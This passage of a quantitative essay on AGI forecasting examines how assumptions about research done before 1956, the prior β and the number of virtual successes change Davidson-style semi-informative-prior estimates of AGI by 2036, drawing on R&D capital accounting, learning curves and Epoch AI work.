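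Suppose a forecaster is sure that nobody could build AGI with less than 1,000 researcher-years of work. In the example, the field's total starts at 96 researcher-years in 1956 and reaches 1,000 in 1978, so this forecaster counts 6.25 doublings from 1978 to 2020. A second forecaster starts in 1956 but credits neighbouring fields with enough earlier work to bring that year's total to 1,000, and counts 6.3 doublings by 2020. The two forecasters count nearly the same number of doublings without AGI, though for different reasons.

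The minimum directly addresses the worry that the earliest doublings had no chance of producing AGI. But it is as easy to abuse as a late start date, because raising it also removes failures from the record. Forecasters should therefore base it on something other than the field's own failures, such as the effort that other very ambitious technologies took.

### Starting stocks in the economics of research

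Economists have faced this problem for decades. A company's research spending affects its productivity for years, and many economists follow Zvi Griliches in treating accumulated research as a kind of capital. Spending records usually begin when the company is already well established, so economists have to estimate what it spent earlier.

The standard solution is the perpetual inventory method. Each year's stock equals last year's stock, less a fraction d that has gone out of date, plus the year's new research. If spending grew at a constant rate g before the records begin, the stock at the start is

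K₀ = E₁/(g + d),

where E₁ is research spending in the first recorded year. The derivation is the same series as before, with each earlier year shrunk a second time by depreciation. If d is zero, the formula reduces to dividing by the growth rate. Applied to the shared example, where the founders and their recruits do 10.5 researcher-years of work in 1956, it gives 96 when nothing goes out of date.

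In practice economists do not set d to zero. In slides on the subject, the economist Hall describes 15% a year as the conventional rate. At 15%, the founders of AI start with 41 researcher-years instead of 96. The support for this convention is shaky, however. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall (2005) tried to estimate the rate for American manufacturing firms between 1974 and 2003 by two methods. Estimates based on research's contribution to output were near zero or even negative, which would mean that old research gained value. Estimates based on the stock market's valuation of research were 20 to 40% a year, depending on the period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics once treated basic research as capital that does not depreciate and wrote off applied research at 10% a year.

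Whether old AI research goes out of date makes little difference to the number of doublings between 1956 and 2020. As long as the headcount grows at 11% a year, depreciation lowers the starting stock of research and every later stock by the same proportion, so the count stays at 9.6. Depreciation matters once growth stops, and Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100. In his count, past research never depreciates, so a field of constant size keeps completing doublings, each taking longer than the last. With 15% annual depreciation, the stock of such a field would settle at 6.7 years' worth of work and stop doubling, leaving a permanent chance that AGI never arrives even if the work continued forever.

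An error in K₀ also matters less to most economists than to forecasters. After ten years at 15% depreciation, only a fifth of the initial stock remains, and new research soon far outweighs it. Most studies use the recent level or growth of the stock, and by then an early error has faded. A count of doublings depends on the ratio of the present total to the initial one, so the error persists. For example, the economists Nadiri and Prucha estimated a somewhat higher research capital for American industry in 1965 than the official figure, possibly because they assumed a different initial value. Their stock then grew a little more slowly, partly because of a higher depreciation rate, and by 1985 it was modestly lower. The choice of series would matter little to an economist comparing productivity in 1985, but someone counting doublings since 1965 would get fewer from Nadiri and Prucha's.

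### Prior experience in learning curves

The same quantity appears in the study of manufacturing costs. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of building an aircraft tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the cumulative number built doubles. Jones's equation gives the same pattern for research effort, and both have the same problem when the cumulative total is near zero. If experience begins with the first aircraft, the first ten aircraft contain 3.3 doublings, so costs should fall steeply.

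Often they don't, because the factory has built something similar before. A variant called the Stanford-B model allows for this:

cost of unit x = a · (x + B)^(−b),

where a and b are constants and B is the experience that the factory brought with it, measured in units of the new product. A factory that starts with B = 10 completes only one doubling of experience over its first ten aircraft. Plotted on logarithmic scales, its costs fall slowly at first and then settle into the usual straight line.

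That shape lets an engineer estimate B from the data without knowing the factory's history. AGI has no comparable curve, because the only observation so far is failure, and an unbroken run of failures is compatible with any value of R₀. There might be a curve for something more measurable, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed score on some test, but it would have to go back to the 1950s to show the effort at the start.

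When a technology's early production records are missing, analysts of learning curves commonly estimate earlier cumulative output by dividing the first recorded year's output by the growth rate of output, which also gives L/g. The formula's use by both economists and engineers is better evidence of its convenience than of its accuracy, because in both cases the early records needed to check it are missing.

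### Starting from the pace of progress

More recent models of AI progress tend not to go back to 1956. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate AI software progress after AI systems have taken over all the research at an AI company. In their central equation, which descends from Jones's, software improves faster when there is more research and becomes harder to improve as it gets better. The equation has no term for a stock of past research. They choose its constants so that the simulation begins with software improving at a given rate.

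A stock is there all the same, and one can solve for it. Recall the researcher-year equivalent of inherited technology. If technology is improving at a rate g_A when the count begins, that equivalent is

R₀ = L/((1 − φ) · g_A),

where φ is again the exponent for how past progress affects present research. In steady growth, g_A equals g/(1 − φ), and the formula becomes L/g once more. The difference is that g_A describes the moment of the start, so the forecaster no longer needs to know anything about earlier years. For ten researchers and φ = −1, technology improving by about 5% a year gives R₀ = 96. An improvement of 20% a year gives 25, and 1% a year gives 500.

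The approach is hard to use for 1956 because nobody can say by what percentage AI improved that year. Progress in present-day software can at least be measured by the computation needed to reach a given result. Davidson and Houlden estimate that "effective compute", which combines hardware and better algorithms, has recently grown roughly tenfold a year, and they attribute half of the progress to software. That makes software about 3.2 times better each year, or 1.7 doublings. In their middle estimate, each doubling of cumulative research yields 1.2 doublings of software, after adjustments for shortages of computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter. Taken at face value, and ignoring the losses from many people working in parallel, this implies that cumulative research is doubling about 1.4 times a year. All earlier research would then equal roughly one year's work at the current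 pace, compared with 9.6 years' work at Davidson's 11% growth.

Neither figure is a measurement, but the contrast illustrates how much the effective starting stock depends on what one counts as the field. Software for large models is a young and very fast-growing speciality within AI, so little research has accumulated in it relative to what its researchers are doing now.

### How many AI researchers there have been

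Every method that uses a headcount needs data on AI researchers, and those data are poor. The sources in Davidson's appendix mostly count papers or conference attendance instead. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose from 10,319 to 88,429 over twenty years. That is an average of 11.4% a year according to the AI Index 2019, a yearly collection of statistics about the field, and Davidson takes his preferred growth rate from this. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but by only 3% a year over the last ten of those years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in unpublished work, estimated growth in the number of researchers at between 3% and 12%.

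For ten founders, R₀ is about 340 researcher-years at the low end of the growth range (3%) and about 50 at the high end (21%). The starting effort therefore differs by 2.7 doublings. The following 64 years contain 2.7 doublings at 3% growth and 17.6 at 21%, so the growth rate has a much larger effect on the later doublings than on the starting effort.

Paper counts may also be a misleading measure of the number of researchers. Growth in papers overstates growth in effort if researchers now publish more papers each, and understates it if papers now have more authors. Davidson would prefer a count adjusted for the quality of the researchers but did not find one.

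He cites two headcounts. In 2019, 22,400 researchers published AI work, 19% more than the year before. A study by the Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that there were 200,000 AI researchers worldwide in 2017. The second figure is about nine times the first despite being two years older, so the two almost certainly count different groups. A count of publishing researchers misses the many people who build AI systems but never publish, while a count of everyone in the industry includes people who apply methods that others invented.

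To get a growth rate from either count, Davidson assumes there were 10 researchers in 1956. Going from 10 to 22,400 in 63 years requires growth of 13% a year. For going from 10 to 200,000 in 61 years, he gives 17%, though the figure is closer to 18%. If there had been 100 researchers in 1956, reaching 22,400 would require only 9%.

The guess about the 1956 headcount therefore affects the forecast twice, through R₀ and through the growth rate. The table shows both effects. In it, R₀ is the headcount divided by its growth rate, and growth continues at the same rate to 2036.

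| Researchers in 1956 | Later count | Yearly growth | R₀ (researcher-years) | Doublings, 1956 to 2020 | Doublings, 2020 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,400 in 2019 | 13% | 82 | 11.3 | 2.8 |
| 31 | 22,400 in 2019 | 11% | 300 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 22,400 in 2019 | 9% | 1,160 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 200,000 in 2017 | 18% | 62 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 200,000 in 2017 | 13% | 800 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

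Guessing fewer founders implies more past doublings, which count as failures, and more future doublings, which count as chances. The ratio between them stays the same because steady growth spreads doublings evenly over time, so the 16 future years always contain a quarter as many as the 64 past years. If the growth rate is instead fixed at 11% and only R₀ varies, the number of failures changes but the future stays at 2.4 doublings. A forecaster has to decide whether to vary the number of founders or R₀ alone before testing how sensitive the forecast is.

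The second row also shows a mismatch in the shared example. Ten founders growing at 11% a year would have become about 7,200 researchers by 2019, a third of the 22,400 who published. To reach that number at the same rate, the field would have needed 31 people in 1956. To reach Tencent's figure of 200,000 by 2017, it would have needed 344, which is hard to believe for such a new field unless many of them belonged to neighbouring fields.

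Assuming steady growth is a simplification. Davidson considers a field that grew at 11% a year until 2020 and 16% a year afterwards. Headcount growth speeds up at once, but growth in the cumulative total speeds up only gradually, because the total includes all the earlier work. By my arithmetic, the total doubles 3.0 times between 2020 and 2036, compared with 3.4 if growth had always been 16%. Slower past growth therefore means fewer doublings ahead as well as fewer behind, which is why he expects it to change his results "not by too much". The ratio of current headcount to the cumulative total is what matters for the future. A new survey of AI researchers would help only if we also had some idea of how many there were in the preceding decade or two, when the field did most of its work.

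Counting research done after 2019, when Davidson's figures end, is also harder because AI systems may do some of it. Davidson and Houlden define full automation of AI research as the point at which a company can replace every researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. By a crude count, a company with 1,000 researchers would then do 900,000 researcher-years of work in a year. In about a month, it would match everything the field does between 1956 and 2020 in the shared example. Davidson notes that his projections of the number of researchers to 2100 exclude this possibility. Once AI systems do a substantial share of the research, the starting effort in 1956 accounts for little of the uncertainty about how many doublings lie ahead, though it matters as much as before for the number of past doublings that failed to produce AGI.

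### Moving the one-dollar start

Davidson tested the one-dollar start for computing power and found that starting from $10 or $100 added only about one or two percentage points to the forecast probability. The test can be repeated with the formula m/(β + n + m). He puts the cost of computation for GPT-3 at about $4.6 million and assumes that the price of computation fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. Together these give a rise of 17.7 orders of magnitude from the one-dollar start, or 59 failed doublings (n). Starting from $10 removes 3.3 of them, and starting from $100 removes 6.6. The number of doublings to come (m) is 11 if the largest system in 2036 costs $100 million to train and 21 if it costs $100 billion.

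The result also depends on β. In his central case, one doubling of researcher-years is worth five doublings of computation, which gives a β of about 91. The forecast is then 7% with the lower spending and 12% with the higher, close to his published figures, and starting from $100 adds at most half a percentage point. His increases of one and two percentage points match a more optimistic case, in which a doubling of computation is worth as much as a doubling of research, the first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/100, and spending reaches $100 billion. The forecast in that case is 24.6%, and it rises to 25.5% when starting from $10 and 26.6% when starting from $100.

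The assumed starting spend of $1 may be a smaller source of error than the price of computation. In the report's main text, that price falls by eleven orders of magnitude after 1956, but a footnote gives 13.5. A dollar in 1956 bought about 650,000 arithmetic operations under the first figure and about 2,000 under the second. The difference is 8.3 doublings, more than the whole range that the test covers, and in the optimistic case the second figure lowers the forecast by about two points. Starting from $1 with the first figure gives a similar amount of computation to starting from $100 with the second.

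## Setting the chance of success for the first doubling

The starting effort determines how many doublings have failed, but not how likely the first one was to succeed. That chance is 1/(β + 1), where β is the number of virtual failures, so setting it requires choosing β. Nobody has compiled statistics on how often a doubling of research achieves a field's main goal. Davidson therefore starts with the chance that the first calendar year of research produces AGI, which is easier to compare across history, and then converts it into doublings.

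### Four comparisons for the first year

He looks for classes of projects that resemble AGI in some respect, works out the first-year chance that fits each class, and gives more weight to those he finds more relevant. The evidence usually covers decades, so he converts it to a single year using the rule that, with one virtual success, the chance of success within the first N years is N/(β + N). If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within a century, β is 300 and the first-year chance is 1/301.

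| Comparison | Assumption | First-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field set out to build | More than 3% succeed within a century | Above 1/3000 |
| | 25% succeed within a century (conservative) | 1/300 |
| | 50% succeed within fifty years (optimistic) | 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten under way, fewer than 0.5 expected in a decade | Below 1/100 |
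| | Ten under way, fewer than 0.25 expected in a decade | Below 1/300 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two so far, with AGI less likely than "any such development" | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies the most informative comparison. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. At face value that gives a first-year chance of 1/76, but a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. If only a third of such projects ever succeeded, a sixth would have succeeded within 75 years, and the chance would be 1/376. His conservative estimate of 1/300 allows for this bias and for AGI being a harder target than most, since a system that can do virtually any cognitive task has to be good at many different things.

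The ambitious technologies that researchers were working on in 2020 provide a check on that reasoning. If being the ambition of a serious field gives one technology a decent chance of arriving, it must do the same for the others, and together those chances should not predict implausibly many inventions. The two ceilings in the table fit the model if each of the ten technologies has already gone about ninety years without success. If research on them had just begun, the same expectations would put the ceilings lower, at 1/191 and 1/391. Davidson puts very little weight on the precise numbers here.

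The reference class of transformative developments addresses the objection that AGI is unrealistic because its effects would be so large. This estimate assumes that there have been only two events of that size in history, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. On those assumptions, the chance of any such event is about 1/130 a year, and the chance of AGI in particular must be lower. But two may be too many, as Davidson allows that no past development may have had an impact comparable to AGI's.

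The mathematical conjectures have the best data, gathered by AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. They are also the least like AGI. The 1/170 figure is a single rate for open conjectures of any age, but the model's input is the chance in the first year, which should be somewhat higher if the easier conjectures are resolved early.

Davidson combines the comparisons by judgment. He favours the range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and if he has to pick one number he picks 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50, and he accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three in either direction. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold to the comparisons, which would probably lower the estimate. Epoch AI also says that the choice of comparisons makes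 a very big difference to the conclusions.

Davidson has another reason to avoid high first-year chances of success. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. After 64 years without success, that probability rises to 29% if the first-year chance was 1/100, 52% if it was 1/20, and 67% if it was 1/10. Davidson finds the larger jumps implausible and counts them as a strong reason to stay below 1/20 and a weak one to stay below 1/100.

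### Converting years into doublings

A chance of success per year doesn't account for how fast a field grows. To correct for this, Davidson supposes that AI research had grown at the rate typical of research fields. He argues that switching from years to doublings should then leave every forecast unchanged.

At 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research, the cumulative total doubles every 16.5 years, so each year holds 0.0607 of a doubling. A first-year chance of 1/300 means 299 virtual failed years, which become 299 × 0.0607 = 18.2 virtual failed doublings. In the same way, the 64 years since 1956 become 3.89 doublings and the sixteen years to 2036 become 0.97. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

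0.97 / (18.16 + 3.89 + 0.97) = 4.2%,

the same as in the calendar-year count, because all the terms shrink by the same factor.

AI research has grown faster than that, at 11% a year, so each year adds 0.151 of a doubling, about two and a half times the normal amount. The years since 1956 then count as 159 normal years, and the sixteen years ahead count as 40. β depends on how hard AGI is, not on how fast AI research has grown, so it stays at 18.2. This is why Davidson's central forecast rises from 4% to 8% when he counts research instead of years.

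With β at 18.2, the first doubling has a 1/19.2, or 5.2%, chance of success. Davidson gives about 6%. His figure could come from multiplying 1/300 by the 16.5 years of a normal doubling, which gives 5.5%, and rounding up. That product is slightly too high because the yearly chance falls during those years. His own results fit 5.2% better, since a β of 18.2 gives a forecast of 8.0% for 2036, close to the 7.9% in his table, while a chance of exactly 6% would give 8.7%.

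The table converts other first-year chances using growth rates of 4.3% and 8.6%. The second rate is the high end of the range that Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found for individual fields.

| First-year chance | β at 4.3% growth (doublings) | Chance for the first doubling | β at 8.6% growth (doublings) | Chance for the first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.0 | 25% | 5.8 | 15% |
| 1/100 | 6.0 | 14% | 11.8 | 7.8% |
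| 1/300 | 18.2 | 5.2% | 35.6 | 2.7% |
| 1/1000 | 60.7 | 1.6% | 118.9 | 0.8% |

Assuming a faster normal growth rate makes AGI look harder, because if research in the comparison fields doubled every eight years instead of every sixteen, those fields needed about twice as many doublings to reach their goals in the same time. Using 8.6% as the normal growth rate lowers the central forecast from 8% to 5.1%.

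Davidson would ideally take the average growth of the research efforts he used to set the first-year chance, but he settles for the national average. He points out that a 4.3% average could come from a few large fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8%. Fields that set out to build something new are more likely to be small, so there is reason to treat the 8.6% figure as more than a check.

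The conversion also implicitly assumes a starting effort. A field completes the same fraction of a doubling every year, including its first, only if its cumulative research was already growing at the normal rate when the count began. With ten researchers and 4.3% annual growth, that requires about 240 researcher-years of earlier work. If the comparison fields typically began with only one researcher-year of earlier work, their first 299 years would contain 26 doublings instead of 18.2, and β should be 26. A forecaster who changes the starting effort for AI therefore has to decide whether the β from the conversion still applies.

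### Why the forecast cannot separate R₀ from β

In an appendix, Davidson compares two observers who each have one virtual success. One gives the first trial a chance of 1/10 and then sees ten failures. The other gives the first trial a chance of 1/20 and has seen no failures. Both now give the next trial 1/20, and after ten more failures both will give 1/30. They now have the same distribution over the unknown chance p, so no later evidence can make them disagree.

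The same thing happens when the trials are doublings. Suppose one forecaster starts the count at 96 researcher-years with β = 18.2, and another starts at one researcher-year with β = 11.6. Research doubles 6.6 times between one researcher-year and 96. If all of those doublings fail, the second forecaster has 11.6 virtual failures and 6.6 real ones, for the same total of 18.2. From then on the two give identical forecasts, including 8% for AGI by 2036.

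That forecast doesn't show whether its author thinks the field started with almost no prior research and had a fairly good chance of success with each early doubling, or started with more research and had a poorer chance. A first-doubling probability is meaningless without a starting effort. A 7.9% chance with a starting effort of one researcher-year describes the same belief about later research as a 5.2% chance with 96 researcher-years.

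The forecaster who started at 96 researcher-years gave a 65% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2020, and the one who started at one researcher-year gave 42%. This difference matters when a forecaster averages several models and adjusts their weights by how well each predicted the failures, as Davidson recommends. Suppose that in 1956 both forecasters also gave a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. By 2020 that chance has risen to about 15% for the one who started at 96 and 21% for the one who started at one, and their forecasts for 2036 are 6.8% and 6.3%. The gap between these forecasts is small compared with the uncertainty in β.

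### Resetting the probability when the starting effort changes

Suppose a forecaster changes the starting effort from 96 researcher-years to one, or to a thousand. This changes n, the number of failed doublings, and the forecaster can then set β in three ways. The first is to keep the same chance for the first doubling, which leaves β unchanged. The second is to keep the same chance of AGI over the field's first century and solve for β. The third is to adjust β to offset the change in n, so that β + n stays the same. The table gives β under each rule, with the chance for the first doubling in brackets, for ten founders and 11% growth.

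| Starting effort (R₀) | Keep the chance per doubling | Keep the chance over the first century | Shift β by the change in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year | 18.2 (5.2%) | 26.1 (3.7%) | 11.6 (7.9%) |
| 10 researcher-years | 18.2 (5.2%) | 22.1 (4.3%) | 14.9 (6.3%) |
| 96 researcher-years | 18.2 (5.2%) | 18.2 (5.2%) | 18.2 (5.2%) |
| 1,000 researcher-years | 18.2 (5.2%) | 14.1 (6.6%) | 21.5 (4.4%) |

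Keeping the century and shifting β move the numbers in opposite directions. The two choices reflect very different beliefs, and the difference is clearest when the starting effort is one researcher-year.

Keeping the chance per doubling the same assumes that each doubling of research is equally likely to succeed, however small the field. On this view, AI went through 6.6 more failed doublings than the forecaster had realised, so the forecast should fall. But the 5.2% chance comes from Davidson's conversion, which assigns it to a doubling that takes a normal field 16.5 years. With one researcher-year at the start, ten founders complete their first doubling in five weeks, and nobody who settled on 1/300 a year meant to give five weeks of work a 5% chance of success. Keeping the chance per doubling would make sense if the evidence were about research effort in the first place, such as a list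 of how many researcher-years past technologies took. Davidson mentions such a list as a possible alternative to his conversion and as a subject for future research.

A forecaster who keeps the chance of success over the first century fixed treats calendar time as firmer evidence than the number of doublings. With the original starting effort, the model gave AI a 45% chance of reaching AGI between 1956 and 2056. (The 25% from the reference class applies to a field growing at the normal rate.) Learning that less research had been done before 1956 gives the forecaster no obvious reason to revise the 45%. The century now contains 21.6 doublings instead of 15.1, so each one gets a smaller chance. This lowers the forecast more than keeping the chance per doubling does, because the extra doublings without AGI still count as failures and β is also higher.

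This rule is the closest to Davidson's own practice. His evidence consists of success rates over fifty or a hundred years. When he changes another part of the model, such as by splitting AGI into several tasks that must all succeed, he resets the first-trial probability to keep the chance within a century the same. But his choice of a century affects the answer. Holding the chance over the first fifty years at 29% would raise β to 34 instead of 26.

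Shifting β whenever R₀ changes expresses a belief about the amount of research itself, such as that a field with 96 failed researcher-years behind it has an even chance of needing more than 28 million. R₀ then marks only where the count begins, and moving it doesn't change the forecast for 2036. But the rule implies a strange view in 1956. A forecaster starting from one researcher-year with β = 11.6 would have had to give a 36% chance of AGI by the middle of 1962, when the total reached 96 researcher-years. The rule also fails if the starting effort is below about forty minutes of one person's work, because β would then have to be negative.

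The median amount of research that AGI takes, as seen from the start of the count, differs widely between these beliefs. With a start of 96 researcher-years, it was 28 million researcher-years. With a start of one researcher-year, it is about 290,000 if the forecaster keeps the chance per doubling, 72 million if they keep the century, and 3,100 if they shift β.

The choice should depend on why R₀ changed. If the forecaster is only describing the same history differently, shifting β is correct. Someone who held β = 18.2 in 1956 and restarts the count in 1978, at a total of 1,000 researcher-years, must add the 3.4 failures since 1956 to β. If the forecaster has learned something about how much work came before 1956, keeping the chance over the first century fits the evidence better, because the reference classes contained nothing about researcher-years. Keeping the chance per doubling has the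 weakest justification of the three, though it happens by default when someone edits R₀ in a spreadsheet.

### One virtual success or half of one

These figures assume one virtual success. The number of virtual successes expresses how confident the forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI before seeing any failures. A large number concentrates belief near the first-trial probability, while a small one gives more weight to AGI being very easy or very hard. Davidson, crediting the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, says the reference classes can guide the choice. A forecaster could justify many virtual successes if AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally hard. But AGI is loosely linked to several classes that differ a good deal, which is a reason to use few.

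Davidson favors 0.5 to 1 virtual successes partly because he finds it intuitive that p, the unknown chance of success per trial, is more likely to lie between 0 and 1 in 10,000 than between 1 and 2 in 10,000. That intuition requires at most 1 virtual success. He mostly uses 1, partly for convenience, because β is then the median number of trials before success. If f is the first-trial probability, the chance of success within 1/f trials is 42% with half a virtual success and about 50% with one.

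For v virtual successes and finely divided trials, the chance of AGI in the next m doublings is

1 − ((β + n)/(β + n + m))^v,

where β is still the number of virtual failures. With v = 1 this is the earlier formula. If the first-trial probability stays the same, halving v also halves β, because the ratio of virtual successes to virtual failures has to stay the same. In the central case β falls from 18.2 to 9.1, and Davidson's forecast for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.8%. In his high case the forecast falls from 15% to 8.8%, but in his low case only from 2.3% to 2.1%.

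The starting effort matters more when v is small because there are fewer virtual failures, so the real failures, and any error in counting them, make up more of the sum β + n. With half a virtual success, each failed doubling counts twice as much in Davidson's update rule as it does with one. Lowering the starting effort from 96 researcher-years to one adds 6.6 failures. If the first-doubling chance stays at 5.2%, this cuts the chance for the doubling after 2020 by 19% with one virtual success, from 3.5% to 2.8%, and by 25% with half a virtual success, from 2.6% to 1.9%. A forecaster who has little idea how hard AGI is therefore needs to choose the starting effort more carefully than a confident one.

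Raising the first-trial probability as well reverses part of the drop in the forecast. Half a virtual success makes early success less likely for the same f, so the first-year chance has to rise from 1/300 to about 1/257 to keep a 25% chance of success over a century of normal growth. This raises the central forecast from 5.8% to about 6.3%. Davidson makes the same adjustment for higher first-year chances and concludes that comparing 0.5 with 1 virtual success at a fixed first-trial probability overstates the difference.

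He also considered fixing the total number of virtual observations instead of the number of virtual successes, but rejected this because it can give a few failures too much weight. A forecaster with twenty virtual observations and a first-trial probability of 1/2 updates slowly, lowering the estimate only to 1/3 after ten failures. With the same twenty observations but a first-trial probability of 1/500, ten failures lower the estimate to 1/750, although someone who expected to need 500 trials should hardly change their estimate after ten. With ten virtual successes, as in the first case, the estimate falls only from 1/500 to 1/501. So a forecaster who resets the first-trial probability after changing R₀ should hold the number of virtual successes fixed, because otherwise the weight given to each failure changes too.

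### Whether there was a first trial

The reader who commented on Epoch AI's explainer denies that there was any clear-cut first trial. The reader also argues that even if there had been one, it would not have had a sensible probability of success, and any probability it did have would have nothing to do with the success of all later trials.

The chance of success on the first trial comes from beliefs about decades of research, spread over as many trials as the forecaster chooses. With Davidson's trials of 0.01% and a start at 96 researcher-years, the first trial takes the ten founders about two hours, and the model gives it a chance of roughly 1 in 126,000. No one could have witnessed that trial as an event, and no one has an opinion about those two hours, but the estimate doesn't require either.

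A forecaster can even leave out the first trial. With one virtual success, β is a median, so the central case gives AI research an even chance of reaching AGI by the time its cumulative total has grown about 290,000-fold from its 1956 level. At 11% growth, that happens around 2076. It is much easier to judge whether 2076 is too early or too late than to judge the chance of success in a two-hour trial.

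This reply works less well against the complaint about later trials. Davidson's evidence from past technologies covers periods of thirty to a hundred years, and the model extends it back to the first day by assuming that the chance per doubling was highest then. A forecaster may accept the 25% chance per century and still doubt that any of that probability belongs in 1956. Models in which AGI requires several steps move that probability to later years.

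The objection also applies to the reference classes. Powered flight took about a century if the count starts with George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799, and twelve years if it starts with Otto Lilienthal's gliding flights in 1891. A median completion time of 75 years depends on many choices like this one. The forecaster has to date the start of AI the same way as the starts of the comparison projects. If those counts start with the first serious sketch, AI's may have to start with Turing or earlier, and more of its history then counts as failure. If they start once a field has working prototypes, AI's may start after 1956.

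## How far the starting choices move an AGI forecast

Davidson's central forecast comes from three numbers. A first-year chance of 1/300 converts to 18.2 virtual failures (β). Research growing at 11% a year gives 9.6 failed doublings between 1956 and 2020 (n) and another 2.4 by the end of 2036 (m). The chance of AGI by then is

2.4 / (18.2 + 9.6 + 2.4) = 8.0%.

Davidson's table has 7.9%. The same formula reproduces the neighbouring entries, 3.2% if research grows at 3% a year and 11% if it grows at 21%, so it is safe to use for cases he did not tabulate. At 11% growth, raising the first-year chance from 1/1000 to 1/50 raises his forecast from 3.3% to 16%. Compared with that nearly fivefold range, the starting effort matters little under some priors and a great deal under others.

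### Four starting efforts

The table uses the shared example, in which ten researchers are at work at the start of 1956 and their number grows by 11% a year. Only the prior and the research done before 1956 (R₀) vary. Each entry is the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming none by the end of 2020.

| Prior | R₀ = 1 | R₀ = 10 | R₀ = 96 | R₀ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 18.2, Davidson's central value | 6.5% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
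| β = 1 | 12% | 15% | 18% | 25% |
| 25% chance of AGI in the first century | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| 45% chance of AGI in the first century | 5.4% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

With β at 18.2, a thousandfold increase in the starting effort raises the forecast by less than two and a half percentage points, because it removes ten failed doublings from a denominator that was about 37. Each extra failed doubling lowers the forecast by a fraction of roughly 1/(β + n + m), which here is about 3% of its value, or a quarter of a percentage point. If the true starting effort is 96, a guess must be about twenty times too low or ten times too high to shift the forecast by a full percentage point. Even starting the count after one second of work gives a forecast of 4.0%.

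A β of 1 is Laplace's rule with a doubling as the trial, so the first doubling has an even chance of producing AGI. The forecasts are higher because this prior is so optimistic, and they depend much more on R₀ because nearly all the doubt comes from the doublings that have already failed to produce AGI. One extra failed doubling lowers the forecast by about 8% of its value, and a guess of R₀ that is wrong by a factor of 1.7 moves it by a percentage point. With R₀ at 96, the prior also gives AGI an even chance of arriving by August 1962, which few people would accept.

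The last two rows fix the chance of AGI between 1956 and 2056 and solve for β. This is the rule for a forecaster who has only learned more about the research before 1956. A 25% chance for that century requires β to be three times the number of doublings in it. With R₀ at 96, the century contains 15.1 doublings, so β is 45. The forecast is then 4.2%, the same as in Davidson's count of calendar years, because the rule doesn't raise the chance of AGI when AI grows faster than other fields. A forecaster who wants to raise it for that reason should use the 45% row, since β = 18.2 implies a 45% chance for the century when R₀ is 96.

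In both century rows, reducing the starting effort R₀ lowers the forecast in two ways, because it adds failures and raises β, which reaches 65 in the 25% row when R₀ is one researcher-year. The forecast therefore nearly doubles between the smallest R₀ and the largest, whereas it rises by about a third when β is fixed at 18.2. The forecasts in the 25% row still change very little in percentage points because they are low.

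### A prior with no virtual failures

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), written for Epoch AI, proposes a rule that appears to let a forecaster avoid choosing β. Forecasts from Laplace's rule depend on the length of a trial, and the proposed rule removes that dependence. In the paper's example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next ten years will also pass without one is 2/3 if the decade is one trial and 11/21 if each year is a trial, and it approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

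Sevilla and Erdil recommend that limit. If nothing has happened during a period T, the chance that nothing happens during a further period t is

1 / (1 + t/T).

They first tried a different prior, one on the rate of events that doesn't depend on the unit of time. It works once at least one event has occurred. With no events, it absurdly implies that none will ever occur, so they add one virtual success.

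Laplace's rule includes one virtual failure that lasts as long as one trial. So β is 1 if the trial is a doubling and 0.01 if it is a hundredth of a doubling, and it approaches zero as trials get shorter. Applied to doublings, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a chance of AGI of m/(n + m), which is 13%, 16%, 20% and 28% for the four starting efforts.

Among the priors compared here, this one depends most on R₀. The rule removes only the arbitrary choice of unit, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster measures the period of failure in doublings or 1% rises, or in years or months. It still matters where the period begins, and on a scale of doublings R₀ marks the beginning. The count of failures is the only term in the denominator, so any error in it passes directly into the forecast.

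The rule also leaves open which scale to use. With R₀ at 96, counting either doublings or years gives 20%, because under steady growth every year contains the same fraction of a doubling. Counting researcher-years gives 81%, because the field in the example does more than four-fifths of its work up to 2036 in the last sixteen years of that period. Anyone who wants the rule to be neutral has to justify doublings as the neutral scale on grounds other than the rule itself.

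Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is too aggressive when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They recommend priors like Davidson's in such cases. Davidson makes a similar complaint about the Pareto distribution, which his own priors approach after many failures. Under its simplest version, one year of failed research implies an even chance of success in the next year. If we count doublings from R₀ = 96, the first failed doubling ends in August 1962, and the rule would then have implied an even chance of AGI by the spring of 1969.

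The warning no longer applies once there have been more failures than the forecaster expected at the start. With a β of 18.2, the rule comes within about a tenth of the forecast from Davidson's prior only after some 180 failed doublings, which would take 1,200 years at 11% growth.

### A prior with an upper limit

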